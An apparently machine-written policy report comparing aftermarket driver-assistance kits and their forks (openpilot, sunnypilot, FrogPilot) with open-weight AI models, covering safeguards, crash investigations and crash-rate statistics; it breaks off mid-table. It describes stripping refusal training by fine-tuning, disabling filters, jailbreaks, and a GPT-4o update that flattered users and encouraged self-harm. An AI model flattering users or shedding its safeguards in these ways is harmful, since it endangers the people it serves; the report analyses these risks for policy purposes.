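# Owner-Modified Driver Assistance and the Fine-Tuning of Open AI Models

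## Driver assistance, open model weights and what owners can change

Driver assistance systems take over part of the driving. They may keep a car in its lane, hold its distance from the car ahead, or do both at once. Most come with the car, but some drivers buy a separate device, stick it to the windshield and install open-source software that they are free to alter. People modify large AI models in a similar way. Several developers publish their models as files that anyone can download and train further, sometimes until a model answers requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppliers of both kinds of system build in safeguards against harm, but the new owner can change the system afterward.

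### Level 2 and the attentive driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, describes driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 developed by the engineering society SAE International. A Level 0 car only warns the driver or intervenes briefly, as automatic emergency braking does. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed. Level 2 controls both at once, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the human's role as "You drive, you monitor." The system does the driving from Level 3 upward. A Level 3 car may still ask the person inside to take over, a Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. Driverless taxis are Level 4, but NHTSA says every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention.

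What separates Level 2 from a driverless car, then, is the duty to notice trouble. A Level 2 car may run for hours on a highway without needing a correction, and its driver has to watch the road for all of those hours, because the design relies on a person to catch what the software misses. It can miss a good deal. In *Limitations*, a page of its documentation, the company comma.ai warns that the steering function of its own Level 2 software may not steer around stopped or slow vehicles, cross traffic, construction barriers, pedestrians or animals. (Slowing for a vehicle ahead is the job of a second function, adaptive cruise control.)

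The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates crashes and makes recommendations but not rules, has studied crashes with driving automation engaged since a fatal one in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Two findings in the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* explain why driver attention is part of the safety design. Level 2 systems have considerable limitations in detecting hazards and holding the right path, so they need a human backup. But drivers who use them have very little to do and can drift away from the driving task for long periods.

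Driver monitoring is the usual safeguard against inattention. A camera aimed at the driver's face, or a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel, estimates whether the driver is paying attention. If not, the system gives warnings and then falls back to a safer state. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, treats monitoring as a required part of a good design. Its rating protocol calls for escalating alerts and an emergency procedure when a driver does not respond. It also asks that lane centering stay on when the driver nudges the wheel, since drivers learn to keep their hands away if every touch switches the system off. In 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars capable of Level 2 to have driver monitoring that can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in front of it.

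### Aftermarket kits, openpilot and forks

An aftermarket kit adds Level 2 driver assistance to a car or replaces the system it came with. Many modern cars have factory lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, so they already accept electronic steering, throttle and brake commands over the CAN bus, an internal network that links the car's computers. The kit sends the same sort of commands over this network, so it adds only cameras and a computer and doesn't need its own motors or pedals.

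The best-known kit is the comma four, a small device that comma.ai was selling for $799 in December 2026. The product page, *comma four*, lists cameras with an all-around view, another camera for distant objects, an infrared light for monitoring the driver at night, and a Snapdragon 845, a processor designed for phones. The kit works with more than 350 car models. Installation takes 15 minutes, according to the *comma four Setup Guide*. The owner removes the trim behind the rearview mirror, unplugs the car's own lane-keeping camera, and connects a harness between the camera and the car. The owner then mounts the device in the center of the windshield, because an off-center device will keep the car off-center in its lane. Removing the kit returns the car to its original state.

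George Hotz founded comma.ai in 2015, and the company released its driving software, openpilot, as open source the following year. Openpilot uses a neural network to predict from camera images where the car should go, and comma.ai trains the network on driving data that users upload. The company says that more than 30,000 cars carry its devices and that they have covered about 414 million miles. In *Safety*, it describes openpilot as a Level 2 system that requires the driver to be alert at all times. The safeguards it lists include driver monitoring and limits on how sharply the software may move the car. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot in September 2026, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven.

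The comma four ships without software that can drive a car. The owner enters a web address, and the device downloads the version of the software hosted there. This can be openpilot itself or a fork, a separately maintained and altered copy, which the code's permissive license allows anyone to make. One popular fork is sunnypilot, whose developers advertise changes to how driver assistance engages and say they follow comma.ai's safety rules as accurately as possible. FrogAi's *FrogPilot* is labeled "unofficial and highly experimental". Its options include stronger steering on some cars and a mode that keeps lane centering on while the driver brakes.

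In a blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai invited owners to experiment with the neural network, the interface, the tuning and even the sensors, but asked them not to change the driver monitoring or the code that decides which commands reach the car.

### Open-weight models and their safeguards

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a large collection of numbers called weights. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes models' weights as "the parameters that define their behavior". To train a model, a developer runs trillions of fragments of text through it and gradually adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next fragment better. In the process, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and, unless someone intervenes, some dangerous chemistry.

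Developers then choose how to release the result. People can use a closed model only through the developer's chatbot or programming interface, so the developer can see who uses it and can restrict, update or withdraw it. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines an open-weight model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall.

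Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a finished model and uses a much smaller set of selected examples. Like the original training, it adjusts the model's weights, but most of the learning that requires heavy computation has already happened. A company might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own support tickets to get a customer service assistant. Fine-tuning on other examples can change which requests the model refuses.

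Developers can put safeguards into a model mainly through refusal training and data filtering. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning in which the developer gives the model harmful requests together with suitable refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines such requests in general. Data filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes certain documents from the training text, such as technical material on dangerous pathogens, so that the model never learns their contents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this first long phase of training, and that it is hard to remove afterward. One filtering method they describe needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Refusal training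 is much easier for an owner to undo than filtering, because the model still has the knowledge and only needs to stop refusing, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to be taught what it lacks.

Other safeguards are separate from the model itself. On a hosted service, an input filter can screen requests before they reach the model, and an output filter can screen replies before the user sees them. Both run on the developer's computers, where the user can't turn them off. A developer can publish such filters alongside an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable.

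They also use OpenAI to show that a developer who releases a model's weights loses the ability to withdraw a faulty version, as well as the filters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

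### The comparison, and three kinds of change

With both driver assistance and open-weight models, a supplier releases a system with safeguards, and an owner beyond the supplier's control can change it. Regulators have decades of practice with cars, and crashes can be counted. Can that experience guide policy on the models?

Neither supplier can do much to stop an owner who ignores its wishes. If a fork weakens driver monitoring, comma.ai's rules ban its developer and users from the company's servers. But the comma four needs no account or subscription, so a banned device presumably keeps working. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a particular copy exists.

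"Change" covers several different acts, however, and an argument that holds for one of them can fail for the next.

The most obvious change is to remove a safeguard deliberately. A driver who dislikes the warnings can edit the monitoring code to delay or disable them, or install someone else's fork that does this. A model's owner can fine-tune it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Only one person needs the skill to make the change, because others can download the result. The Centre for Future Generations found thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Their makers had deliberately stripped out the safeguards. Running a model without its filters also removes a safeguard, and it takes no work.

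Owners can weaken a safeguard by accident while changing something else. For example, a programmer rewriting how a fork engages steering might unknowingly break the check that returns control to a driver who brakes. Comma.ai guards against this sort of mistake by requiring any fork that changes the safety code to keep the full set of safety tests and pass them. The effect is less intuitive in models. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning with no harmful aim brought out harmful behavior in models that had been relatively safe as released. Testing after every change might help. A legal ban on removing safeguards would do little about accidental weakening, because the people responsible did not intend it and may not know it happened.

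People can also defeat a safeguard from outside, without changing the software. If a car measures attention by the force on the steering wheel, a driver can fix a weight to the rim to imitate a hand. A product sold for that purpose is a defeat device. The equivalent for a model is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the model's refusals. These methods also work on systems that nobody can modify, such as factory driver assistance and closed models, so the harm they do is not an argument against openness in particular. Anyone estimating marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do, has to subtract the harm from these methods.

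Some changes are hard to classify. FrogAi presents FrogPilot's always-on lane centering as a convenience, useful on curves and in traffic, but a safety engineer who thinks the brake pedal should cancel everything would call it the removal of a safeguard. The developer's intentions do not settle the question, and it is usually more productive to ask what the car now does when the driver brakes.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

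Design documents and source code show what a supplier intended and, where the code is public, what a given version will do. Anyone can compare a fork with the original line by line, but the code doesn't show how many people run the fork or how they drive with it.

Measuring actual harm requires crash reports, but a crash count means little without knowing how much the system was used. The 414 million miles that comma.ai reports were driven in cars with its device, but in an older count by the company, openpilot was driving for only a little over half of the distance. Crash reports are also incomplete. The NTSB found that Ford had no means of learning about two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that met the federal criteria for reporting. The maker of a device that owners install themselves is unlikely to learn of crashes more reliably than a carmaker does.

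Studies of drivers can isolate the effect of monitoring in a way that crash reports cannot, because researchers can vary the monitoring, hold other conditions constant and record where people look. However, the volunteers know they are being watched and may behave better than an owner driving alone on a familiar road.

The legal record shows whether regulators could act against the seller of a product, the developer of free code or the driver, and under what powers. It is poor evidence about safety, because regulators may leave a product alone for many reasons other than safety.

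Fine-tuning experiments on open models let researchers test the same model before and after a change. They can measure tamper resistance, which is how much data, computation and skill it takes to remove a safeguard. But a harmful answer in a laboratory has not hurt anyone, and researchers would need to test separately whether it would help a real attacker.

Studying the modified models in circulation gets closer to real use. Researchers can count the altered versions on public sites and how often people download them. They rarely find out how people then use them, since downloaded models run on private machines and no usage data is sent back. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the policy institute IISD, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace. A low count of known harms from these models may therefore mean that few occurred or that they went undetected.

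## The design record: openpilot's safeguards and what forks change

Comma.ai publishes openpilot's code, release notes and safety requirements, so an outsider can follow a steering command from the camera to the wheel.

### From camera image to steering command

The device photographs the road 20 times a second, according to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an unofficial guide to the code. At 56 mph, the car travels 1.25 m between pictures. The software first corrects each picture for the device's angle, which varies with how the owner mounted it on the windshield.

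A neural network, called the driving model, then computes where the car should go. One part condenses the images, and a second part turns the result into a course. Older versions predicted a path, and a separate planner calculated how sharply to steer. Comma.ai's *Releases* page describes a later model in which the network outputs the curvature of the turn directly.

This model learned to drive from recordings of human drivers, not from written rules. *openpilot 0.9.0* notes that it came to obey traffic lights and stop signs without anyone telling it what they were. For *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai trained it entirely in a learned simulation, in which another neural network generates the driving video. An inspector therefore can't find a line of code that specifies what the car will do when it comes up behind a parked fire truck.

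To control speed in the default mode, a planner estimates the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead from the images and, if the car has it, radar. It then plans smooth acceleration over the next few seconds, up to the speed the driver has set. An older version of this code, *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, limits acceleration to 1.6 m/s² from a standstill and 0.6 m/s² at 40 m/s (89 mph). In an optional "experimental mode", the driving model sets the speed, and comma.ai told users to expect frequent mistakes.

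A control program converts the plan into messages for the particular car 100 times a second. The same steering force turns some cars more than others, and even tire wear affects how much a car turns, so on many car models openpilot learns the car's response as it drives.

On some cars these messages concern only the steering. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese report on the company from 汽车商业评论, explains that openpilot controls both steering and speed on some models, while on others the factory adaptive cruise control still handles following distance and braking. This difference affects what openpilot can do about an inattentive driver.

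### The last check before the car acts

Before reaching the car, the messages pass through the panda, a small separate computer that runs its own safety code. This code is written in C, a language common in car electronics, and comma.ai holds it to stricter coding rules than the rest of openpilot.

The panda sends nothing when it starts up. Its safety code lets control messages through once the driver turns on cruise control. It blocks them again when the driver cancels cruise control or presses the brake, even if the driving software keeps issuing commands.

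The safety code also checks the size of each command. In an older version for Toyotas, a steering command had to stay within a fixed range and could not climb from zero to the maximum in less than 1.5 seconds. The car's own power steering would also have ignored a command outside that range.

Comma.ai derives these checks from a few requirements: the driver must always be paying attention and able to take back control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the company assigns immediate override and the limit on sudden movement to the panda. It concludes that none of openpilot's "functional safety" depends on the neural network, so it is relaxed about owners swapping in a different driving model.

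The conclusion is correct but limited. A badly trained model cannot turn the wheel harder than the panda allows. But the panda has no camera, so it can check whether a command is moderate but cannot detect when a moderate command, or none at all, is taking the car into the back of a truck. Comma.ai replies that at Level 2 "doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver must never rely on the car to act. This is true only if the driver is watching, since a car that does nothing while approaching a stopped vehicle at 80 mph will crash unless someone brakes.

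Driver monitoring runs on the main device, alongside the software that owners are free to edit. The panda, a separate safety computer, does not check that the driver is watching, so it would not detect if someone weakened the monitoring.

The panda blocks messages in ordinary use. On one older release, comma.ai counted 152 times in about 40,000 hours of engaged driving when openpilot shut off immediately because its record of the car's state didn't match the panda's. The company traced these mismatches to bugs in its code for particular car models, so they are evidence that the mechanism works but don't measure how many crashes it prevented.

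According to *openpilot Documentation*, comma.ai runs automated tests on the software after every change. For the safety code, it has added mutation testing, which deliberately introduces small errors to check whether the tests catch them.

### How far the car can swerve

In *Safety*, comma.ai says openpilot limits steering so that, at maximum actuation, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 m sideways. The company bases this limit on two international standards for driver assistance, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622.

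Distance under constant acceleration is half the acceleration times the time squared, so the acceleration here is 2 × 1 / 0.9², or about 2.5 m/s². That is a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, a firm push that everyone in the car would feel. (Steering takes a moment to build up, so a real car would start more gently and finish more sharply.)

Suppose the car is 1.9 m wide and centered in a 3.7 m lane, a typical width on an American highway, with 0.9 m to spare on each side. If the steering failed at its limit, the car would reach the lane line in a little under 0.9 seconds. A driver with hands near the wheel might catch the error around then. After 1.5 seconds the car would be 2.8 m off course and almost entirely in the next lane. The limit gives an attentive driver a chance to correct an error but does little for one looking at a phone.

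Sideways acceleration on a given curve rises with the square of the speed, so a front-wheel angle that is harmless in a parking lot would turn the car violently on a highway. On some Fords, the safety code therefore allows less curvature as the car goes faster.

### Why gentle braking is a compromise

Comma.ai also limits braking, and *Limitations* warns that openpilot may not cope when a situation calls for abrupt braking. It also says that the system sometimes brakes for no reason and that large metal plates, among other things, can confuse it. If the car made a full emergency stop for a metal plate, it could be hit from behind.

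The documentation gives no single figure for the braking limit. The older Toyota version allowed 0.3 g, or about 2.9 m/s². The table compares an assumed cap of 3.5 m/s² with 8 m/s², roughly what a driver can get from good tires on dry pavement. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, and it excludes reaction time. The last row is the highest speed a driver can set, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026).

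| Speed | Stopping distance at 3.5 m/s² | Stopping distance at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mph (25.0 m/s) | 89 m | 39 m |
| 82 mph (36.7 m/s) | 192 m | 84 m |
| 90 mph (40.2 m/s) | 231 m | 101 m |

The braking cap keeps false alarms harmless, but it also prevents openpilot from making a real emergency stop. If openpilot were driving at 82 mph and first recognized a stopped car 120 m away, braking at the assumed cap, it would still hit the car at about 50 mph. A driver who braked hard from the same point would stop with 36 m to spare.

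A higher braking cap would help only when openpilot detects the obstacle in time. Comma.ai lists stationary vehicles in the lane among the things that can impair its cruise control.

Many cars have a backup in factory automatic emergency braking, a separate system that can brake harder than cruise control does. Release versions of openpilot leave this system working while openpilot drives, according to comma.ai, but a fork may not.

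### Watching the driver

A second camera in the device faces the driver. One program estimates which way the driver's head is turned and whether the eyes are open, and recent versions also check for a phone in the hand. Another program uses these results to determine whether the driver is distracted, taking into account factors such as the car's speed and whether the driving model predicts braking. In 2026 comma.ai widened the tolerance for drivers who look into a turn as the car steers through it, which removed about 7% of all alerts.

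Head position is a crude guide to attention, so the engineers tried to measure readiness more directly. *openpilot 0.9.0* describes how they trained the monitoring network to predict, from a picture of the driver, whether that person was about to intervene. They also trained it to distinguish people in moving cars from people in parked ones, who have less reason to watch the road. The first version detected subtle distraction well, but it also flagged relaxed drivers who were watching the road with their heads tilted. After the team corrected for this with some hand-labeled images, the new method found 15% more distractions with no extra false alarms.

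CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018) describes how openpilot originally responded to inattentive drivers. A driver who looked away for more than two seconds got a visual alert, which was easy to miss while looking away. After six seconds, openpilot kept steering but gently slowed the car, eventually to a standstill, and beeped until the driver took over. According to the current documentation, openpilot gives escalating warnings, and a driver who disregards them may be unable to use it for a while.

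Openpilot can slow a car to a stop only if it controls the speed. On a car where it only steers, it can sound the alarm and stop steering, but the factory cruise control may well continue at its set speed. If openpilot stops steering while the car is still moving at that speed, the result could be worse than if it had done nothing. Two owners with the same device and software can therefore have quite different protection if they fall asleep. The emergency procedure that the IIHS asks for would be hard to provide on the steering-only car without help from the factory system.

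This division between cars has shifted over time as Comma.ai has extended its own speed control to more models, including several Fords, often offering it first as an option for testers.

The camera can fail in darkness or glare, or when the driver sits partly out of view. Comma.ai warns that the camera cannot always detect a tired driver, and advises people not to use it to measure their own attention.

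### The rules for forks

Comma.ai's current rules forbid forks from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation. If a fork's developer changes any of the safety code, the fork loses the right to use the openpilot trademark, and it must pass the full set of safety tests, expanded to cover anything new. The penalty for breaking any of these rules is the server ban.

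This is slightly more permissive than *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, which advised developers to leave the panda code alone. Developers may now change the safety code and stay in good standing as long as the tests still pass, but any weakening of driver monitoring breaks the rules.

Some features once treated as unsafe have also become ordinary options. Openpilot used to switch off whenever the driver pressed the accelerator, and the panda had a setting labeled "unsafe" for people who wanted to avoid this. Comma.ai defended the setting by saying that Tesla and General Motors allowed the same thing. The release notes for *commaai/openpilot v0.8.14* later list it as an ordinary option. Anyone who had classed every fork with this feature as having removed a safeguard would have had to change their mind.

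Two forks treat the safety rules very differently. One of them, sunnypilot, has a list called *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, which covers changes that its official versions do not support. The first is making driver monitoring less strict. The others would weaken the driver's ability to switch off speed control. Speed control must end when the driver brakes and must not resume by itself when the driver releases the pedal, and the system must disengage when the driver turns off the main cruise switch. The developers threaten to ban violators from sunnypilot's channels and comma.ai's.

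The list covers speed control but not steering. Sunnypilot lets drivers work the pedals while the software steers, which is hard to reconcile with comma.ai's earlier statement that the brake must always cancel everything. Comma.ai seems content with this, since it chose sunnypilot as the first fork whose drives it would use to train its models.

Apilot is an openpilot fork for Hyundai and Kia cars. Its developer tells users that comma.ai has put it on a list of unsafe forks, probably because of its changes to the monitoring code and its convenience options. The developer also warns that anyone who installs Apilot and uploads data will be banned and that users are responsible for any accident, and advises people with doubts to install the official version instead.

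One of Apilot's convenience options turns on cruise control when the driver releases the brake, and sunnypilot explicitly prohibits something very similar. Another option brings the car closer to the vehicle ahead, and the developer labels it a collision risk. In some configurations, the factory automatic emergency braking is off. A driver using one of these would lose the backup for openpilot's gentle braking, possibly in exchange for smoother stops at traffic lights.

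The warning at the top is honest and better than no warning. But it protects only the person who reads it, and other road users have no chance to decline the risk.

### What a server ban can and cannot do

Comma.ai's servers store recordings of drives and let owners review them or locate a parked car. A banned owner loses these services, and a banned fork's drives no longer help to improve openpilot on the cars its users own. These losses matter to a developer who wants a large following. Compliance has allowed hundreds of Sunnypilot users to contribute training data.

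The ban does not stop the driving software from working, because all of it runs on the device and can steer the car without authorization from a server.

Comma.ai also has to find the violators. It can recognize a fork when the device connects to its servers, but openpilot's documentation tells users they are free to turn off data collection. Losing access to those servers may not matter much to some owners, because MoreTore's *connect killer* is an open-source replacement that someone else already hosts.

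The company has also tried legal pressure. A forum post titled *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code* reproduces a letter in which the company's outside lawyers told a user to stop modifying openpilot's steering and discussing the changes in public. They called the activity unsafe and unauthorized, and cited the terms of service. The permissive license mentioned in the post's title appears to be the weak point in this approach.

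comma.ai's rules also don't cover the car's own parts. In *Comma 3 Fork*, a forum thread, a sunnypilot user describes driving 5,000 miles with altered power-steering software that triples the force openpilot can use. The user argues that this is reasonable on a Honda Clarity, whose factory limit is very low, but calls the same change unsafe on some other cars. If this one person's account is right, it weakens an argument comma.ai makes for its design, that the car's built-in limits offer protection whatever the software does.

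### Why owners modify their cars

Most people who buy the device are probably not trying to remove safeguards. 汽车商业评论 describes a typical customer as someone who already has a car, doesn't plan to replace it, and finds the factory system disappointing. Some factory lane keeping acts only when the car nears the line, so the car wanders from side to side. Other systems fail on fast curves. The customer comments that comma.ai chose for its page *100+ million Miles driven* are mostly about long trips, including one from Prague to Belgrade and back. One driver reports feeling more alert after such trips.

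Owners of the Ocean, an electric SUV, cannot get hands-free driving from its maker, Fisker, which has gone out of business. *Fisker Went Out Of Business Before Giving The Ocean Hands-Free Driving* (Tsui, 2026) reports that comma.ai's device now provides it. A rule against all aftermarket driver assistance would leave these owners without the feature.

Cost is another likely reason. Some carmakers charge a monthly fee for their best driver assistance, while openpilot doesn't require one. Comma.ai does sell a subscription, comma prime, but it is for extras such as storing more drives. It is unknown how many people buy the device to avoid a subscription.

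Forks attract people who want features that comma.ai doesn't offer. FrogPilot (2025), for example, added weather adjustments and a page of personal statistics. Its developer had been collecting data for months on users' alerts and how often they engaged the system. This data could help safety researchers, who otherwise know little about how much people drive with forks. 快科技 reports that FrogPilot was running in one of the fatal crashes under federal investigation.

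Part of openpilot's appeal is that a camera can replace the requirement to keep touching the wheel, and comma.ai accepts either method as long as one is active. But the camera's alerts can be irritating too. In *Comma AI self driver assistant*, a discussion among owners of Ford's electric pickup, several people complain about phone detection. Some had to move a phone from its dashboard mount because openpilot wrongly detected that they were using it. One asks why monitoring gets stricter as the driving gets better, when common sense suggests it should loosen.

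In *Safety and Driver Attention*, comma.ai's engineers argued that nobody mistakes a system for a superhuman driver while it makes frequent errors, but that people might once the errors are hours apart. Their argument is convincing. Drivers stay alert when a car drifts every few minutes, but if it fails only once in ten hours, they may have stopped watching the road long before it does.

Still, the complaint about false alarms deserves an answer. Another participant in the thread warns that heavy-handed monitoring may push people to forks with no monitoring. Comma.ai has worked on reducing false alarms, assembling 80 images of drivers with a mounted phone they weren't using to check its newer phone detector. Reducing false alarms removes a reason to switch without weakening the safeguard.

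One user in the same thread says that at least one seller offers copies of comma.ai's device with no driver-facing camera, running a version of sunnypilot without its safety code. This is weak evidence, because the user names no seller and gives no sales figures, and another participant asks whether such forks exist. That participant also believes comma.ai keeps such forks off its newest device, although the device accepts any web address at setup. Both agree that some drivers hang a weight on the steering wheel to fool factory systems, and the first user thinks this trick is more common than using the copies.

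## Crash reports and federal investigations

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007. It covers openpilot and the last three devices that comma.ai has sold to run it, about 30,000 units. The agency knew of five crashes in which a car with one of these devices hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured a total of eleven others, some seriously. (Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) reports 14 injuries because it includes the three deaths.) According to Lambert, NHTSA learned of the crashes from company reports, a consumer complaint and its own inquiries to police.

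A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA gathers records, then either closes the case or moves to a fuller engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. So far it has found no defect, though it says openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". The agency has also confirmed that comma.ai's system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", but as 汽车商业评论 points out, a device can be on without controlling the car. If a driver was steering and braking unaided, openpilot did not cause the crash.

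Besides what the camera can detect, the investigation covers driver monitoring, which would be among the "safeguards that are intended to ensure safe operation" that Carscoops quotes NHTSA as planning to examine.

NHTSA appears to have taken no further step. At the start of December, the ten newest investigations in its public database dated from October 23 to November 19, and none was an engineering analysis of comma.ai's products. TechCrunch asked comma.ai and George Hotz for comment in September, and neither had replied when it published, according to IT之家's summary of its report.

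NHTSA's opening summary also quotes comma.ai's advertising, including "hands free driving for the car you already have" and the claim that openpilot "[c]an drive for hours without intervention". According to the fine print, the driver must stay alert. These statements are compatible because a driver can watch the road without holding the wheel. But a buyer may remember only the advertised claims, and journalists also blur the distinction between hands-free and self-driving. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes* applies the term "self-driving" to a Level 2 system.

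汽车商业评论 suggests that driver monitoring may encourage too much trust, because people who expect an alert may feel safe paying less attention. That is plausible, but no public information about the five crashes shows what the drivers had read or believed.

### The crashes with public details

The best-documented crash happened on Interstate 10 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, on the evening of February 1, 2026. According to Louisiana State Police's *Two Killed in Ascension Parish Crash on Interstate 10* (2026), local officers had left an empty, marked police SUV in the left lane with its emergency lights on while they dealt with another crash. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit the SUV from behind, killing both of the RAV4's rear passengers and moderately injuring its driver and front passenger.

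In its report to NHTSA, comma.ai said the device "appears to have been running" third-party software, which 快科技 identifies as FrogPilot. The version and the owner's settings are not public. 快科技 also says that forks bypass some of openpilot's safety restrictions. This is true of some forks, but the remark is general and not a finding about the RAV4.

State police did not know in February whether the driver was impaired, and planned to send samples for toxicology tests. WBRZ's *Washington man accused of driving high on MDMA* (2026) reports that police arrested the driver in August on two counts of vehicular homicide. If the accusation is true, the driver's impairment, openpilot's known weakness with stationary vehicles, and whatever the fork had changed could all have contributed to the crash. Intact driver monitoring might not have helped, because a camera-based system could easily classify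 a drugged driver as attentive if he faced the road with his eyes open.

In September 2025 a 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead of it on a Missouri highway at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries. Honda, drawing on a police report and lawsuit papers, says the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep. The car was still traveling at roughly its set speed, so it seems neither the driver nor any system braked much before the impact.

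This crash raises the most direct questions about driver monitoring. According to 汽车商业评论, investigators need to find out whether monitoring was active, whether it detected the problem, what warnings it gave and what the system did when the driver failed to respond. They also need to know whether openpilot or Honda's own cruise control was managing the Accord's speed, since openpilot could have slowed the car only if it was controlling the speed. At 82 mph a car covers 183 m in five seconds, so a driver who dozed off that close to the other vehicle might have hit it soon after the first warning. The public accounts do not say whether the device ran official software or a fork.

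Even less is known about the July 2026 crash near Mona, Utah, in which a 2021 Toyota Corolla equipped with openpilot hit a stopped sedan at about 56 mph. The driver's condition, the software version and whether openpilot was engaged are not public. At that speed, even a car limited to gentle braking can stop in about 90 m. If openpilot was driving and had a clear view of the sedan, late or failed detection is therefore a more likely explanation than its braking limit.

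Lambert found four of the five crashes in NHTSA's public data, which does not include the fifth report. The Louisiana crash was the only fatal one Lambert identified, so the missing report presumably concerns the other fatal crash, which killed one person. Nothing is public about the car, road, software or driver in that crash.

### How a crash gets into the federal record

Most of these details come from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. It requires the companies it names, such as carmakers and developers of driving software, to report certain crashes involving automation.

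Under the original criteria, which NHTSA set out in a 2022 summary, a company had to report a crash if a Level 2 system had been in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. NHTSA streamlined the reporting requirements in an amendment that took effect in June 2025.

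Without the 30-second window, the order would miss many relevant crashes, because a driver who sees the danger at the last moment will brake, which usually switches the system off before impact. But the window also includes crashes in which the driver had been fully in control for 20 seconds. A report under the order shows that the system was in use shortly before a crash, and investigators still have to determine whether it contributed.

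A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford sells BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, and two of its cars were in fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to see how its systems performed, but it had not designed that program to send back crash data.

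If a large carmaker can miss two deaths, it can more easily miss a crash that sets off an airbag and puts someone in the hospital overnight, since federal investigators are unlikely to ask about it. Reports can also be late. PBS reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for filing some reports several months after the crashes, when the rule allowed five days. The data available today may therefore omit some of the latest crashes.

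comma.ai has one advantage over Ford in learning about crashes, because its device films the road and by default uploads some of what it records. This doesn't help if the owner has turned off uploading, the device runs a banned fork, or the crash destroys it. comma.ai is least likely to hear about crashes involving modified software, so comparing forks with official openpilot would probably make the forks look safer than they are.

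Carmakers also report crashes involving comma.ai's devices, as Honda did for one in Missouri, but they depend on others to notice the device. A police officer who mistakes the device for a dashcam will record the crash as an ordinary rear-end collision.

Other errors can make the number of reports too high, even while the list of crashes is incomplete. NHTSA warns that a company may file several versions of a report, and that some companies have confused Level 2 systems with higher levels of automation. A device maker and a carmaker could also both report the same crash.

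### Crashes per mile

Comma.ai says that cars with its devices have covered 414.6 million miles. Two fatal crashes over that distance is 0.48 per 100 million miles.

Two crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If crashes happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k crashes is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. After two observed crashes, the usual 95% interval for λ runs from 0.24 to 7.22. If λ were 0.24, two or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if λ were 7.22, two or fewer would be equally unlikely. Dividing both ends by 4.146 gives a range of about 0.06 to 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a 30-fold difference.

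The US death rate has recently been a little over 1 per 100 million miles, which is higher than comma.ai's 0.48 but well inside the interval. NHTSA's *The Briefing Room* reports that the rate for the first half of 2026 was the second-lowest for any half-year on record. The national figure counts deaths rather than fatal crashes. Counting deaths raises comma.ai's figure to 0.72, since one crash killed two people.

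So even at face value, the numbers can't show whether cars with openpilot are safer or more dangerous than average. The mileage total is also the wrong one to use. Openpilot was engaged for only 56% of the distance in comma.ai's older count, and the total goes back years, whereas the three crashes with public dates all happened between September 2025 and July 2026. Using the whole total would be fair only if someone had checked the earlier years for fatal crashes and found none. The table shows how much the choice of mileage matters, assuming for illustration that a quarter of the miles are recent and that both fatal crashes happened in that period with openpilot engaged.

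| Miles counted | Distance | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All miles | 414.6 million | 0.48 | 0.06–1.7 |
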